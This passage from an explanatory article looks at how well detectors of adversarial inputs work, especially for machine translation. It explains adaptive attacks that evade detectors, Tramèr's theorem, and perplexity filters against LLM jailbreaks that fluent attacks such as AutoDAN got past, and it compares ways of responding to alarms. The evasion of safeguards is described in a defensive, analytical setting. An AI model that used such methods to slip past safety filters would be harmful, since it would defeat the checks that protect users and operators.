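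One detector measured how typical an image's internal values were, much like the density methods for text. It failed on colour photographs even when the attack was not adapted to evade it, rating the manipulated image as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

The most robust detector measured how much a network's outputs disagreed under dropout. On colour photographs, it caught 95% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner's first attack adapted to this detector succeeded 40% of the time. A better version succeeded 98% of the time, although it changed the photographs about five times as much, which people still could not see. Testing only the first adapted attack would have made the detector look much safer than it was.

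### Why a strong detector implies a strong classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to distrust very good detection results. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels a clean input, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε, the largest change an attacker can make. Then anyone can use the detector to build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version of that input within ε/2, without any option to reject.

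The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within distance ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and return that input's label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the clean original, which lies within ε/2 of the altered input. Any other accepted input the search might find is also within ε/2 of the altered input, so it is within ε of the original, where every label the detector gives is correct.

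Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust within ε/2 yields a detector robust within ε. The search can be computationally impractical in both directions, so the proof does not provide a usable classifier.

Tramèr used the result to check 14 published image detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For one detector, the claimed accuracy was 75% at a distance where the implied classifier would also reach 75%, but the best existing classifier reached 30%. The claims could still be true, since unlimited computation might help in some unknown way. Tramèr's simpler explanation is that most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks.

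### How far the proof applies to translation

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. The number of replaced words is such a distance, so a detector that withstands changes to four words implies that a text classifier exists that can withstand changes to two. For a detector that withstands only one changed word, half the distance is less than one word, so the proof guarantees nothing for altered text.

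The search is also finite for text. A 20-word sentence with 50 possible substitutes per word has about 476,000 versions with up to two changes. That is far too many to check in live use, but an experiment on a few sentences could check them all.

Similarity of meaning is harder to handle because it is not transitive. "Hard" can replace "firm" in one sentence and "difficult" in another, but "firm" and "difficult" are not synonyms. A series of small changes can therefore produce a sentence with a different meaning, even if a reader accepts each change. Common similarity scores such as BLEU do not obey the triangle inequality either.

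Translation also lacks the fixed label that the proof assumes. If a detector rejects "Take 15 mg", the search might find that the detector accepts "Take 50 mg" and return a perfect translation of the wrong dose. The proof could apply only if the search were limited to sentences with the same meaning, and identifying those sentences is itself a difficult language task. Tramèr's result is therefore a reason to be suspicious of claims of near-perfect detection in translation, but it does not show that such detection is impossible.

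### Does detection at least make attacks harder?

A detector that an attacker can evade may still be useful if evading it takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues argued this about attacks that get language models to answer forbidden requests. They estimated that searching for an adversarial text took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacking an image, because an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but has to replace whole tokens. Their perplexity filter caught almost all the nonsense strings that the original attack produced. When they also optimized the attack for low perplexity, it succeeded only about as often as requests with no attack.

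That protection did not last. Later in 2023, *AutoDAN* (2023) reported attacks so fluent that a perplexity filter would have needed a false-alarm rate above 90% to keep their success below 60%. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks. Training a detector on known attacks does not solve the problem either. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) found that one such detector missed far more of the attacks designed against it than its untrained version did.

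In translation, Sadrizadeh and colleagues' fluent attack was also more successful than the less fluent one they compared it with, so a perplexity filter may not make an attacker's task much harder.

How much extra work a detector makes for an attacker depends on how the attacker can test inputs. If the detector catches 90% of attempts independently, an attacker needs ten attempts on average and causes nine alarms. An operator could notice nine alarms from one account. But an attacker with a copy of the detector, or a similar enough one, can make those attempts on their own computer without alerting the operator. Keeping the detector's parameters and exact scores secret therefore helps somewhat, though Carlini and Wagner's results show that secrecy alone is not a dependable defence.

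### What to do with an alarm

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. A response is worthwhile if

(share of real alarms) × (benefit when real) > (share of false alarms) × (cost when false)

In the first example, there are 111 false alarms for every true one, so a response is worthwhile only if it does at least 111 times as much good on a manipulated sentence as harm on a clean one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the figure is about 1.1. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes similar measures for network intrusion and notes that they may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are. There seems to be no such published estimate for translation.

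The table applies four responses to the 10,089 alarms in the first example.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Effect of 10,089 alarms | Tolerates many false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to translate | The reader gets nothing | 9,999 clean sentences withheld | No |
| Warn the reader | Unnecessary doubt | A warning on 1% of sentences, nearly always needless | To some extent |
| Re-translate with another system | One extra translation | About 1% more translations | Yes |
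| Send to a human | Delay and a translator's time | 336 hours of work at two minutes each | No |

Of the possible responses, refusal harms honest users most. Shire and Kim note that a wrongly blocked input never reaches the model, so no later step can correct the mistake. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) adds that false alarms interrupt legitimate work and reduce trust in the safeguard. Refusal makes more sense for rare and unambiguous signs, such as backspace characters in the source, than for high perplexity.

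A warning leaves the translation available, but readers may learn to ignore warnings if almost all of them are false alarms. A warning is more useful if it specifies the problem, such as a number that differs between the source and the translation. Even someone who can't read the source can then ask the sender about that number.

Re-translating flagged text with a second system takes little enough computation to use on thousands of false alarms. Jain and colleagues likewise concluded that an operator should not discard prompts with high perplexity but could pass them to another defence. If the two translations have the same meaning, the operator can deliver the first without bothering the reader. But attacks often work on more than one system, so agreement does not prove that the translation is right.

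Human review is the best response when a wrong translation could lead to an arrest or a medical error, but only if few texts reach the reviewer. An operator can reduce the number by re-translating flagged sentences with a second system and sending the reviewer only those where the two translations disagree. If they disagree for 80% of the flagged manipulated sentences and 2% of the flagged clean ones, the reviewer gets 72 manipulated and 200 clean sentences, which take about nine hours to check instead of 336. However, the operator then misses 28 of the 100 manipulated sentences instead of ten.
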